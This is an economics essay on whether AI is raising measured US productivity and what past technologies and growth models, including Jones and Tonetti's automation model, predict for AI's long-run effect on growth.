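In his San Francisco talk, Jones tied long-run growth in income to growth in the number of people looking for ideas. That number may stop rising, because birth rates are falling in most rich countries and the share of people who can become researchers has a limit. If it does, and no machine takes over the work, growth in the leading economies should slow over the following decades, whatever new technologies they adopt. Whether growth slows under those conditions will be a test of the research explanation.

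## Is AI already raising measured US productivity?

US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it, and AI use spread during the same years. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to the speedup. Erik Brynjolfsson thinks gains from AI were visible in the 2025 figures. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sees a small effect. Staff at the Federal Reserve think most of the speedup has other causes.

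### The latest figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that nonfarm output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, as output grew 3.7 percent and hours 0.1 percent. Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

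The recent productivity growth rate of 2.2 percent matches the average since 1947. It looks fast only compared with the weak 2010s, so whatever held productivity back in that decade may simply have eased.

The third-quarter productivity figure will probably change. On November 25, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026). Nonfarm business produces about 76 percent of GDP. If it produced all of the extra output and the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, productivity growth for the quarter would rise from 3.6 to about 4.8 percent, and growth over the year from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent. The bureau will publish its own revision on December 8, 2026.

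The table shows how much recent estimates have changed. Figures are percent growth in nonfarm output per hour, with quarterly growth at annual rates.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Productivity figures are revised when estimates of output or hours worked change. The Bureau of Economic Analysis updates the national accounts every September, and the 2026 update changed productivity figures going back to 2021. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, without changing output. Together with a rise in the fourth quarter, this lifted estimated productivity growth since 2019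 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. The estimate was 2.1 percent by September and 2.2 percent again in November. Revisions of one or two tenths matter because the speedup that economists are trying to explain is about 0.7 points a year.

### Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025

Brynjolfsson made the best-known case that AI was already raising US productivity in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He noted that statisticians had just cut their count of jobs by about 403,000 while output had stayed strong. He thought the economy was moving from the phase of the J-curve in which firms invest to prepare for AI to the phase in which they benefit.

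The official figure for US productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.3 percent, 0.9 points above the 1.4 percent average. Brynjolfsson's estimate was 1.3 points above that average, so the official speedup is nearly a third smaller than his.

Part of the gap comes from the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson cited GDP growth of 3.7 percent for that quarter before an official figure was available. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of September 2026, nonfarm business output grew at a rate of only 1.3 percent that quarter. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, but a shortfall of that size would lower the average for the year by about 0.15 points.

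Measured growth also depends on which periods are compared. The official annual figure compares average productivity in 2025 with the average in 2024. Comparing the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024 captures only the growth that happened during 2025. By that measure, growth was 2.5 percent in the September data, when the official annual figure was still 2.1 percent. Brynjolfsson's number was therefore somewhat high.

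His argument about jobs is weaker. The 403,000 jobs were about a quarter of 1 percent of US payrolls, so removing them raises the level of output per worker by about that much. But the revision contains no information about why the same output took fewer hours. The cause could be AI, lower immigration, retirements, or firms that hired too many people after the pandemic and then gradually shrank.

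### Did firms just work harder?

Strong demand raises measured productivity by leading firms to work their staff and machines harder, so economists try to remove this effect before crediting any technology with the gains. Robert Gordon suspected that it explained much of the late-1990s boom.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly series, developed by John Fernald, that tries to correct for this:

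adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − change in how hard firms use their workers and equipment

Nobody records effort directly, so the series infers it from the length of the working week in each industry. Firms that need more from their staff usually ask for both longer hours and more effort per hour. Longer weeks are therefore a sign of more effort, and of machines running for longer. Official productivity figures do not make this correction, so the 0.8 percent TFP growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for 2025 would include any gain from staff working harder.

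The adjusted series is volatile from quarter to quarter, so it is more useful for measuring change over several years than for dating a turning point. It also relies on a stable link between hours and effort, which the pandemic disturbed when millions of people began to work from home. AI could disturb it again. If employees finish their work sooner with AI and go home earlier, the method would count the shorter week as a drop in effort, add that supposed drop back, and overstate the improvement in technology.

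Demand has probably helped raise measured productivity recently. Furman estimates that AI-related spending and rising share prices have lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, and he thinks some of the additional output is a temporary rise above what the economy can sustain.

### What started the speedup

Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve staff economists, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates the spread of generative AI. They think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity. They report that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

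In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson dates the faster productivity growth from mid-2022, after the pandemic's swings had unwound. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy when productivity picked up. He mentions another possible cause with better timing, the jump during the pandemic in the rates at which Americans changed jobs and started businesses. Both tend to move workers to more productive firms, and economists had blamed declines in both for part of the slowdown after 2004.

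None of this rules out AI as a cause of growth since then, because one force could have started the speedup and another kept it going. Syverson writes that AI becomes a more plausible driver the longer the speedup lasts. That seems right when the rival explanation is the pandemic, because a burst of job changes should fade. It is less persuasive when the rival explanation is business formation, since a young firm can keep growing for a decade.

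The annual figures are too noisy to show whether AI is raising productivity growth. Productivity grew by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, and by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. AI use rose throughout, while growth peaked in 2024, but this doesn't rule out an AI effect. Growth in a typical year is 1.5 percentage points above or below the average for many reasons, so a gradual AI contribution of a few tenths of a point would not be detectable in four observations.

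Price measurement may also hide some of AI's effect on productivity. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the software now includes AI features. If a program becomes 10 percent more useful and its price rises 10 percent, but statisticians record the whole increase as inflation, the improvement won't appear in real output or productivity figures. The size of this error is unknown, but software is about 2 percent of the economy, so even a 10 percent error in one year would hide only about 0.2 percent of output.

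### Comparing sectors

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have sped up more in sectors that use AI more. Syverson checked this using a 2025 Census Bureau survey that measures the share of companies using AI in each sector, with large employers counting for more. Use was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and accommodation and food services.

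For each sector, he multiplied productivity growth by the sector's share of all hours worked to get its contribution to national productivity growth. He then subtracted the contribution for 2007 to 2019 from the one for 2019 to 2025. Sectors that used more AI had larger increases, but the relationship was weak enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Retail accounts for much of that, because its productivity sped up greatly although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson says he is living dangerously by looking at the figures this way, and the warning is fair, because dropping the sector that fits worst after seeing the results will usually strengthen the pattern. Retail is also an odd sector to drop, since it was among the leaders of the computer boom.

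His measure gives large sectors most of the influence. If productivity growth rises by one point in a sector with 10 percent of all hours, the sector's contribution rises by about 0.1 points. The same increase in the information sector, which has about 2 percent of workers, adds about 0.02 points. A small sector full of AI users can therefore hardly move on the chart. The measure is useful for showing where national growth came from, but it is a poor test of whether AI makes its users more productive.

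The dates are a bigger problem, because the later period starts three years before ChatGPT and the survey measures AI use at the end of that period. People in finance and professional services can also easily work from home, so a gain from remote work would look just like a gain from AI. Splitting the later period at the end of 2022 would help, because if the heavy users of AI had already sped up by then, AI was not the reason.

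Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis tried a more formal version of Syverson's comparison. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, estimated its effect indirectly from the accounts of individual industries. In their main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. Like Syverson's result, theirs weakens under other assumptions about timing.

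Analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful link between AI and productivity at the national level, but they did find gains of about 30 percent in customer support and software development (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). Customer service representatives and software developers together are about 3 percent of American workers. Even if every one of them became 30 percent more productive, national output per hour would get a one-time increase of roughly 1 percent.

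### What firms and workers report

Studies of particular tasks give the strongest evidence that AI can raise productivity. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at one company as it introduced an AI assistant, and found that agents who had it solved about 15 percent more problems per hour. But speeding up a task does not guarantee that the whole firm becomes more productive. Rinehart (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that the quality of work can stagnate or fall when people rely on AI too much or use it for tasks beyond its abilities, and that gains also depend on complementary investments.

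*Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026 by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI. More than 80 percent of firms said it had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at all.

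These answers limit how much AI could have raised productivity by then. To account for a speedup of 0.7 points a year over three years, AI would have had to raise output per hour by about 2 percent. If four-fifths of output came from firms with no gain, the remaining fifth would have needed an average gain of about 10 percent. That is possible for a software company but seems unlikely across a fifth of the economy. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the answers, though, and they may understate the gains. An executive may not know that staff are using a chatbot to write reports, and may round a gain of 1 percent down to zero.

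American firms were somewhat more positive in a survey of nearly 750 executives by economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and at Duke University, reported in the working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). *AI, Productivity, and Work*, an August summary by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Executives reported that AI had raised productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and high-skill services. They attributed the gains mainly to better products and more demand, and less to cutting costs.

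However, executives perceived larger gains than could be measured. The gap may reflect a delay, because if AI helps a firm design a product faster, the staff feel the benefit months before the product earns anything. It may also reflect optimism, since an executive who has just approved an AI budget has some motive to believe that AI is helping. If delay is the cause, revenue per worker at these firms should catch up within a few years.

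The Danish study is the most careful one on workers, because it does not depend on anyone's impression of the results. In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as software development, accounting, teaching and journalism. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed since the arrival of ChatGPT for workers who used chatbots and those who did not.

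In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard have since revised the paper as *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), which Syverson cites among the studies that find little effect on employment so far.

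The study rules out a large early effect on workers' pay or hours, but productivity may still have changed. Someone who saves an hour a week and uses it for more work has the same recorded hours and, for a while, the same salary, so the employer's extra output does not appear in pay and hours records.

The 3 percent also gives a rough idea of the possible effect in the United States. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that nearly 40 percent of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using AI tools by late 2024. If all of them saved 3 percent of their working time and used it productively, total labor would in effect rise by 1.2 percent. Workers receive a little over half of business income, so output would rise by about 0.6 percent, or 0.3 points a year over the two years since ChatGPT's release. This estimate is generous for those years, because many of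 the 40 percent used AI only at home, and the Danish occupations were chosen for being suited to chatbots.

All of these numbers are already old for a technology that changes this quickly. The Danish surveys asked about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which mostly answered questions and drafted text. Today's AI systems can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. A small effect in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the effect in late 2026, except in firms that still use AI as they did in 2024.

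### Building data centers and using AI

Building the data centers that run AI also affects GDP. Growth from building them and growth from using AI can look alike in the statistics for a few quarters, but they have different causes and could end at different times.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated how much the AI investment boom has contributed. Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP, on data centers and on computers and communication equipment. He calculated that this spending rose above its 2015–2022 trend in mid-2024 and exceeded it by 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He then used the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one that had no such boom.

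The boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because most of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures domestic production, so when an American company imports a $30,000 server, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, leaving GDP unchanged. Furman assumed that imports made up 75 percent of the additional spending, including about 90 percent of spending on computers and 10 percent of spending on construction. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP in domestic production. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, also found that the boom's contribution to growth is much smaller once imports are subtracted.

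Data centers also compete with other projects for money. In Furman's model, the Federal Reserve responds to the added demand with higher interest rates, which reduce spending on things like housing. Private investment outside data centers, computers and communication equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on factory construction, adjusted for construction costs, fell 22 percent over the past year. AI did not cause all of these declines, but they show why data center spending can't simply be counted as an addition to GDP.

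Rising share prices have raised GDP about as much as building data centers has. Seven companies tied to the data center boom account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. When Furman added this extra spending to the model, the total effect on GDP was about 0.6 percent.

Little of this is productivity growth. Furman estimates that the two effects together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, so roughly half of the additional output came from more people working. The other half, about 0.3 percent, would raise output per worker. Over the two and a quarter years since mid-2024, that is a little over 0.1 points a year, compared with a speedup of 0.7 points that began earlier. The gain would also reverse if the boom ended. In the model, if the building stopped and the share gains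 were lost, GDP growth would fall by about half a point in the following year, and part of that would show up as weaker productivity even if AI worked as well as before.

Furman's simulation deliberately leaves out what the data centers produce once they are running. The growth accounting that Oliner and Sichel used for computers in 1994 gives a rough estimate of that output. The excess spending adds up to about 1.5 percent of a year's GDP. If each dollar of it earned 36 cents a year, as they assumed for computers, it would add about 0.5 percent to GDP, or 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. The true contribution so far is probably well below that, because many of the buildings are unfinished and AI companies use much of the computing power for research and for training new models, which earns nothing until later. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the services sold from new data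 centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has.

Such services would count mostly as capital deepening, not as TFP growth. Brynjolfsson has in mind a larger gain, which would come from firms that get more out of AI than they pay for it because they have reorganized their work around it. Furman thinks a small gain of this kind has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

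## What do past episodes predict for AI, and could AI break the pattern?

AI's effect on measured productivity is still too small and too recent to extrapolate, so forecasters use the record of earlier technologies, counts of the tasks AI can do, or models of how new ideas drive growth. Their forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to explosive growth within a few decades. Most of that range comes from disagreement about whether AI will help people invent things, as computers did, or take over the inventing.

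### Another boom like the earlier ones

The simplest forecast is that AI will do what earlier general-purpose technologies did. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson estimates that they raised growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two. The table applies that boost to an American who earns $80,000 today and whose income would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

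| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No boom | $97,500 | $118,900 |
| Boost of 1 point a year | $107,500 (10% more) | $144,500 (22% more) |
| Boost of 1.5 points a year | $112,800 (16% more) | $159,200 (34% more) |

After 20 years the boom is worth $26,000 to $40,000 a year to this person, though it is still a level effect.

These figures may be too high, because they assume that growth without AI would stay on the old trend. Baily and colleagues warn that the boost from older information technology, including earlier AI, may be fading, and that generative AI would have to match it to keep growth at its past rate. Output per hour grew by only 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. If that is now the underlying rate for income too, an AI boom would raise income growth to 2.5 to 3 percent a year. Income after 20 years would then be 10 to 22 percent above the old trend, rather than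 22 to 34 percent.

Some enthusiasts expect AI to add 5 to 10 percentage points to annual growth for a few years. Syverson notes that no whole economy has had such a boost, and thinks it might displace workers faster than other employers could hire them. Three years at that pace would raise output by 15 to 32 percent, about as much as past booms did in one or two decades.

Past episodes are a poor guide to the timing of any productivity surge from AI. American factories had their surge about 35 years after the first electric motors, and the computer boom began about 40 years after businesses started buying computers. AI should spread faster because it runs on computers and networks that firms already own. But most of the earlier delay came from redesigning work, and it isn't clear that cheap software makes that any faster.

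### Counting the tasks

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity from the tasks it could do, using Hulten's rule, which weights an improvement by the share of the economy it affects. He estimated that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value, and that it would be cheap enough to use in about 23 percent of those within ten years. Using it would save about 27 percent of labor costs, and labor was about 57 percent of the cost of the work. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.7 percent more output from the same inputs after a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year.

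Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and used numbers from other studies. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel got about 0.7 percentage points a year. The inputs multiply one another, so no single input has to be ten times as large to produce a tenfold gap. The last two columns of the table are illustrations, not published estimates.

| | Acemoglu's inputs | Inputs that give 0.7 points | Much more capable AI |
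|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks open to AI | 20% | 45% | 50% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 70% | 90% |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| Labor's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Extra TFP growth a year | 0.07 points | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

The share of tasks worth automating has the most room to rise. Acemoglu took his figure from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images) at the prices of the time, and prices have fallen quickly since. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

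The labor saving has probably risen too, since the 27 percent came from experiments in which people used early AI assistants for writing and customer support. AI can now do much longer tasks without help. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and that the best Claude model of March 2024 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore reasonable for the AI of 2023 but too low for the AI of 2026.

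These gains are in TFP, while Syverson's range is for output per hour. When technology improves, firms also buy more equipment. If capital earns 40 percent of income, the gain in output per hour eventually becomes about two-thirds larger than the gain in TFP. Acemoglu's gain then becomes 0.12 points a year, the same as steam engines, excluding railways, added in Britain between 1850 and 1870. Aghion and Bunel's becomes 1.2 points, the size of the gain in an ordinary boom. The gain in the last column becomes 2.4 points, about twice that of an ordinary boom.

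This method cannot forecast a lasting break in the growth trend, whatever inputs are used. The formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do, so it leaves out new products and faster invention.

### The cost of checking

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) doubts that AI will save much labor. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, he argues that computers sped up calculation and the search for information without making the results less reliable. An online source was the same as the one on the library shelf, and spreadsheets did not make up their results. AI produces the finished work itself, and its errors can look plausible, so an expert has to check it. Frey calls the time this takes a verification tax.

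Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief. With AI, drafting takes one hour and checking takes four, so the lawyer saves half the time. If checking takes nine hours, the saving disappears. More accurate AI doesn't necessarily help, because a lawyer who must look up every citation spends the same time whether one in ten or one in a thousand is false. The saving grows only when the lawyer can safely check a sample, or when a machine can do the checking.

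Frey's evidence fits this account. Customer-support agents became more productive with an AI assistant, and they handled standardized questions whose answers are easy to judge. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19 percent longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting it, waiting for it and correcting its output. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers had caught.

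The programming result is now the weakest of these, because it comes from a trial with early-2025 tools and programmers can check code quickly by running it. The invented citations show how much harm careless use can do, but software that looks up each case in a database would have found them. Frey accepts that audit trails and professional standards could reduce the harm, but thinks courts, insurers and regulators will take years to build them.

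Checking is a weak link, and Frey's argument is a good reason to expect slow gains in law, medicine and finance, but it doesn't show that AI will raise growth less than the computer boom did. Making and using information technology made annual growth only about 0.7 percentage points faster during that boom, for nine years, and Frey gives no comparable estimate for AI.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

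How long the gains last depends on what kind of invention AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised growth only while people were installing bulbs. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led to a long series of further inventions whose boosts to growth overlapped. The compound microscope helped scientists make discoveries. The paper calls such tools "inventions in the method of invention", and its other examples include the telescope, the DNA sequencer and the corporate research laboratory.

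They find that the case for AI as a general-purpose technology like the dynamo is strongest on continued improvement and weaker on widespread use. A Census Bureau survey found that about 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88 percent a few months earlier. The Census sample is representative, so it includes few large companies, while McKinsey's consists largely of them. In a Gallup poll, half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it every day.

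The evidence that AI makes research more productive, as the microscope did, mostly shows that researchers use it. Scientists are 0.9 percent of American workers but accounted for about 6.4 percent of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in early 2025. Patents related to AI rose by half soon after 2018 and stayed at that level. But requests for help with scientific discovery were only 0.9 percent of the total, and most of those were for building mathematical models. An early version of the paper by Baily and colleagues cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. They removed the citation after the study author's institution questioned whether the work was genuine.

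"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI is probably both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool that makes research more efficient, like the microscope. It predicts a noteworthy rise in productivity, but says the size and timing are very uncertain.

In Jones and Tonetti's model of ideas, a one-time gain in research productivity raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, so even a very good research tool, such as a microscope, need not make growth permanently faster. To keep growth higher, the tool would have to keep improving faster than new ideas become harder to find. AI might do that if it did the work of improving itself.

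### When machines do the research

For most of history, population growth created this kind of feedback loop. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra income no longer led to more inventors. Davidson argued in 2021 that AI able to do nearly all human work would restore the loop, because a country could use extra income to build more chips and run more AI workers.

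In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu based a similar argument on returns to scale. With a given stock of ideas, twice as many workers and machines produce about twice as much, so an economy that doubles its inputs and also improves its ideas more than doubles its output. Reinvesting that output has not made growth accelerate because investment can't double the number of human workers, but it could double the number of AI workers.

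Suppose output takes 20 years to double, and each later doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before. The second takes 14 years, the third about 10 and the fourth about 7. However many doublings there are, they take less than 67 years in total. Economists call this infinite output in finite time. Nobody expects it literally, because land, energy and raw materials would set limits, but growth in the model keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

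In Jones and Tonetti's equation for ideas, growth speeds up only if each doubling of the stock of ideas raises research effort more than eightfold. With human researchers, better ideas alone have not raised effort that much. If AI did the research, better ideas would raise research effort by providing more income to spend on it, making chips cheaper, and making the AI programs more efficient, so that each chip did more research.

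The loop also depends on physical production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a sequence in which AI first speeds up AI research, then technology in general, including robots, and finally industry, as robots build more robots and factories. More factories then make more chips for AI research. But people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, so this industrial stage would start gradually.

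In many growth models where machines can do every task, growth eventually reaches 20 percent a year or more, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* It also says that most economists who study AI leave out the possibility of AI improving itself, while most work on explosive growth leaves out the practical limits of running an AI laboratory. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects weak links to slow the process.

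### What machines contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti built a model with both the feedback and the weak links, and chose its parameters to match US history, which required estimating how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, people or machines can do each task, firms use whichever is cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

No statistical agency records how fast machines have taken over tasks, so researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each part of the economy and estimate how far machines did each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, on average, they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

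As workers concentrated on fewer tasks, their effective productivity in the model grew by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. The actual figure was 2.3 percent, so automation explains all of the growth. All other sources of growth, including people's progress at any given task, added up to about −0.1 percent a year. This seems plausible because the total excludes gains from rising education, which the official figures already subtract from TFP. For example, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

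Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, so improvements in machines must have accounted for slightly more than all of that growth. Machines earned 35 percent of income on average, so to contribute that much they had to improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that machines' share of income, which was actually 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvement would have added almost nothing. TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage points a year lower, and 87 percent of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

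Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing at first, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. The 87 percent attributed to automation therefore includes decades of later progress in the machines. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved the same machines at the same pace even if nobody could put them to new uses, which is unlikely.

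The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 the loss is 57 percent, and with 0.5 it is 134 percent, meaning that TFP would have fallen. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their advantage over people could be as small as 0.1 points, and most of the growth would have come from elsewhere. The results have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, reports that automation explained around half of growth and that machines improved 5 points a year faster than people. The 87 percent figure comes from a late March version that Jones and Tonetti call preliminary. Their more general point, that machines add most to growth by taking on new tasks, is easier to accept, since computers did the same in the 1990s.

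### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more research. They run the model with two sets of parameter values.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth then rises slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend, which is a smaller gain than a strong boom produces.

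In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. In a later version that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

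The computer-industry case is more useful as an estimate of how long weak links could delay a growth explosion, even under very favorable conditions, than as a description of the present. It has growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the current pace, so the whole economy would first have to jump to the rate of progress of its fastest industry.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If people must do 3 percent of them forever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work. Such tasks might include, at least for several decades, calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the historical-pattern case, these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of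 steady 2 percent growth which one lay ahead.

One number, Φ, determines where the model ends up when people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. It measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above one, growth explodes, and below one it settles at

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, assumed to be 1 percent a year. Φ is 2.06 in the computer-industry case and 0.95 in the historical one. With 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, although the economy would take far more than a century to get there. With 0.9 it would settle at 9 percent, and with 0.8 at 4 percent.

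The value of Φ depends heavily on ChatGPT's figures. Φ is roughly people's rate of improvement plus 1.43 times the yearly rate at which machines take over tasks, all divided by the growth rate of output. With rates of 0.5, 1.7 and 3 percent respectively, Φ is close to one. If machines took over tasks half as fast, Φ would be about 0.57, and growth would settle at only 1.3 percent. The model is therefore unreliable for the distant future. Its forecast of slow change over the next few decades is more reliable, because growth speeds up slowly whenever Φ is anywhere near one.

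### Are the weak links too strong?

The main objections to the model concern how quickly AI could take over the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognized all its parts. He suggests five changes.

The model could be changed to let inventors concentrate on bottlenecks. It assumes that every new idea improves work on all tasks, whereas in practice firms would pay most for progress on whatever was holding them back. Jones and Tonetti could reply that firms always had this incentive, so the historical pace of automation already includes its effect. That is a good reply if AI resembles past machines, but a weaker one if AI makes it much easier to work on the hardest tasks.

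Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed up AI research in particular. A model with a separate stock of AI ideas could have much faster feedback. The size of the speedup would depend on how far progress in AI carries over to construction, nursing and the other tasks that limit output.

He also doubts that the difficulty of finding ideas will stay the same once AI can search and combine earlier work. In the model, if the exponent in the equation for ideas, k × R / Q^3, fell from 3 to 2.8, Φ in the historical-pattern case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.02, and growth would explode instead of settling down. But the explosion would take a very long time to arrive, since even with a Φ of 2 it takes almost 40 years. Only a much larger change in the exponent would affect the next few decades.

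Another suggestion is to add digital workers, a kind of labor that firms could increase by investing. Jones and Tonetti's model arguably includes them already, because a machine in it can replace a person completely at any task. The difference would be how many tasks were automated at once. A loom automated only weaving, but a general digital worker might take over thousands of kinds of office work within a few years. The disagreement is therefore about the yearly rate of 1.7 percent, which comes from machines that each did a few things.

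Coey's last suggestion is to let people and machines work together on a task in the model. The model assigns each task to one or the other, so better machines never help people with their remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at those tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by judgment. If AI tools raised that rate to 2 percent, the rough formula would put Φ at about 1.5. Customer-support agents have already gained far more than 2 percent from AI, but that was a one-time jump, and the 2 percent gain would have to recur every year.

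The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the historical rate of automation no longer applies. In its view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the effect. The blog forecasts robots that match a typical person at general labor by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. At 30 percent, output doubles about every two years and eight months.

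Jones and Tonetti's figures give some support to the idea that the rate of automation can change. Machines have taken over tasks in the software industry much faster in recent years than before, but in private business as a whole the rate has slowed slightly since 2000. The weak-links argument also has a partial answer. If machines can do every task that growth requires, it no longer matters how badly one task substitutes for another, and things like energy limit growth instead.

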